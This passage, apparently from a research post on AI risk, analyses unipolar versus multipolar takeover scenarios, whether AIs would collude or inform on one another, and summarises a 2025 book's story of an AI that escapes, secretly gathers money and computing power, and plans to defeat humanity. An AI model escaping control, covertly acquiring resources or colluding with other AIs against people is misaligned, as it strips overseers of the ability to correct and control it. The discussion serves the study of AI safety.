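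A sudden jump in capability also may not produce a single dominant AI. Several laboratories using the same published research and similar chips might reach a threshold within days of each other. One laboratory might also train several versions of its system and run them all. Whether those versions amount to one power or many depends on how much their goals differ.

The probability people give to a unipolar outcome can depend on how they define it. In another online discussion, one participant put the chance between 50 and 90 percent, counting any case in which one AI and its copies are well ahead or the leading AIs are too similar to have a serious conflict. The other participant preferred to call an outcome multipolar whenever the AIs have significantly different values. The first then agreed that a multipolar takeoff was more likely than not under that definition, though neither had changed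 their forecast of what the AIs would do.

The first participant mainly expected AIs to cooperate well enough that people couldn't stay in control by playing them off against each other. The second participant asked whether people could forbid such cooperation and rely on AIs to report it, much as dictators survive partly because plotters inform on one another. The second participant conceded that this was unlikely to work for very long, since most dictatorships eventually face a coup or revolution, but thought even a few years might be enough to improve alignment. Research on whether AIs would inform on each other could therefore be useful even to someone who expects them to cooperate eventually.

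Whether AI progress is continuous is therefore a poor guide to whether many-AI analysis matters. That depends more on whether leads last, whether the leading AIs have different goals, and whether people can influence how those AIs cooperate. Christiano and Yudkowsky mainly argued about growth before AI becomes dangerous, which doesn't resolve any of these questions.

### The 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares keep the emphasis on alignment in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They divide history into the time before AI can kill everyone and the time after. Developers can experiment and correct their mistakes before that point, but what they have learned must work on the first real test after it. This division doesn't require a fast takeoff, because even if AI improves over thirty years, there will be a first time that AIs could win a fight with humanity.

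As Collier argued, the division matters less if progress is continuous, because lessons are more likely to carry over when the AIs just before the line closely resemble those just after it. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that an AI has a new reason to act once it expects to win, even if its abilities have barely changed. Yudkowsky made the same point to Christiano in 2021.

The book's illustrative story also separates a takeover from foom. After a change in how it reasons, a company's new AI becomes much more capable, escapes, and secretly gathers money and computing power. It delays making itself superintelligent because it doesn't yet know how to build a smarter successor that would share its goals. Meanwhile, it worries about rival AIs that other developers might build. The AI needs a lead over those rivals, but it gains a great deal of control before recursive self-improvement begins.

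The story is still about one AI, whose competitors matter mostly as threats to its plans. Yudkowsky and Soares's general argument would work just as well for a group of unaligned AIs that could defeat humanity together.
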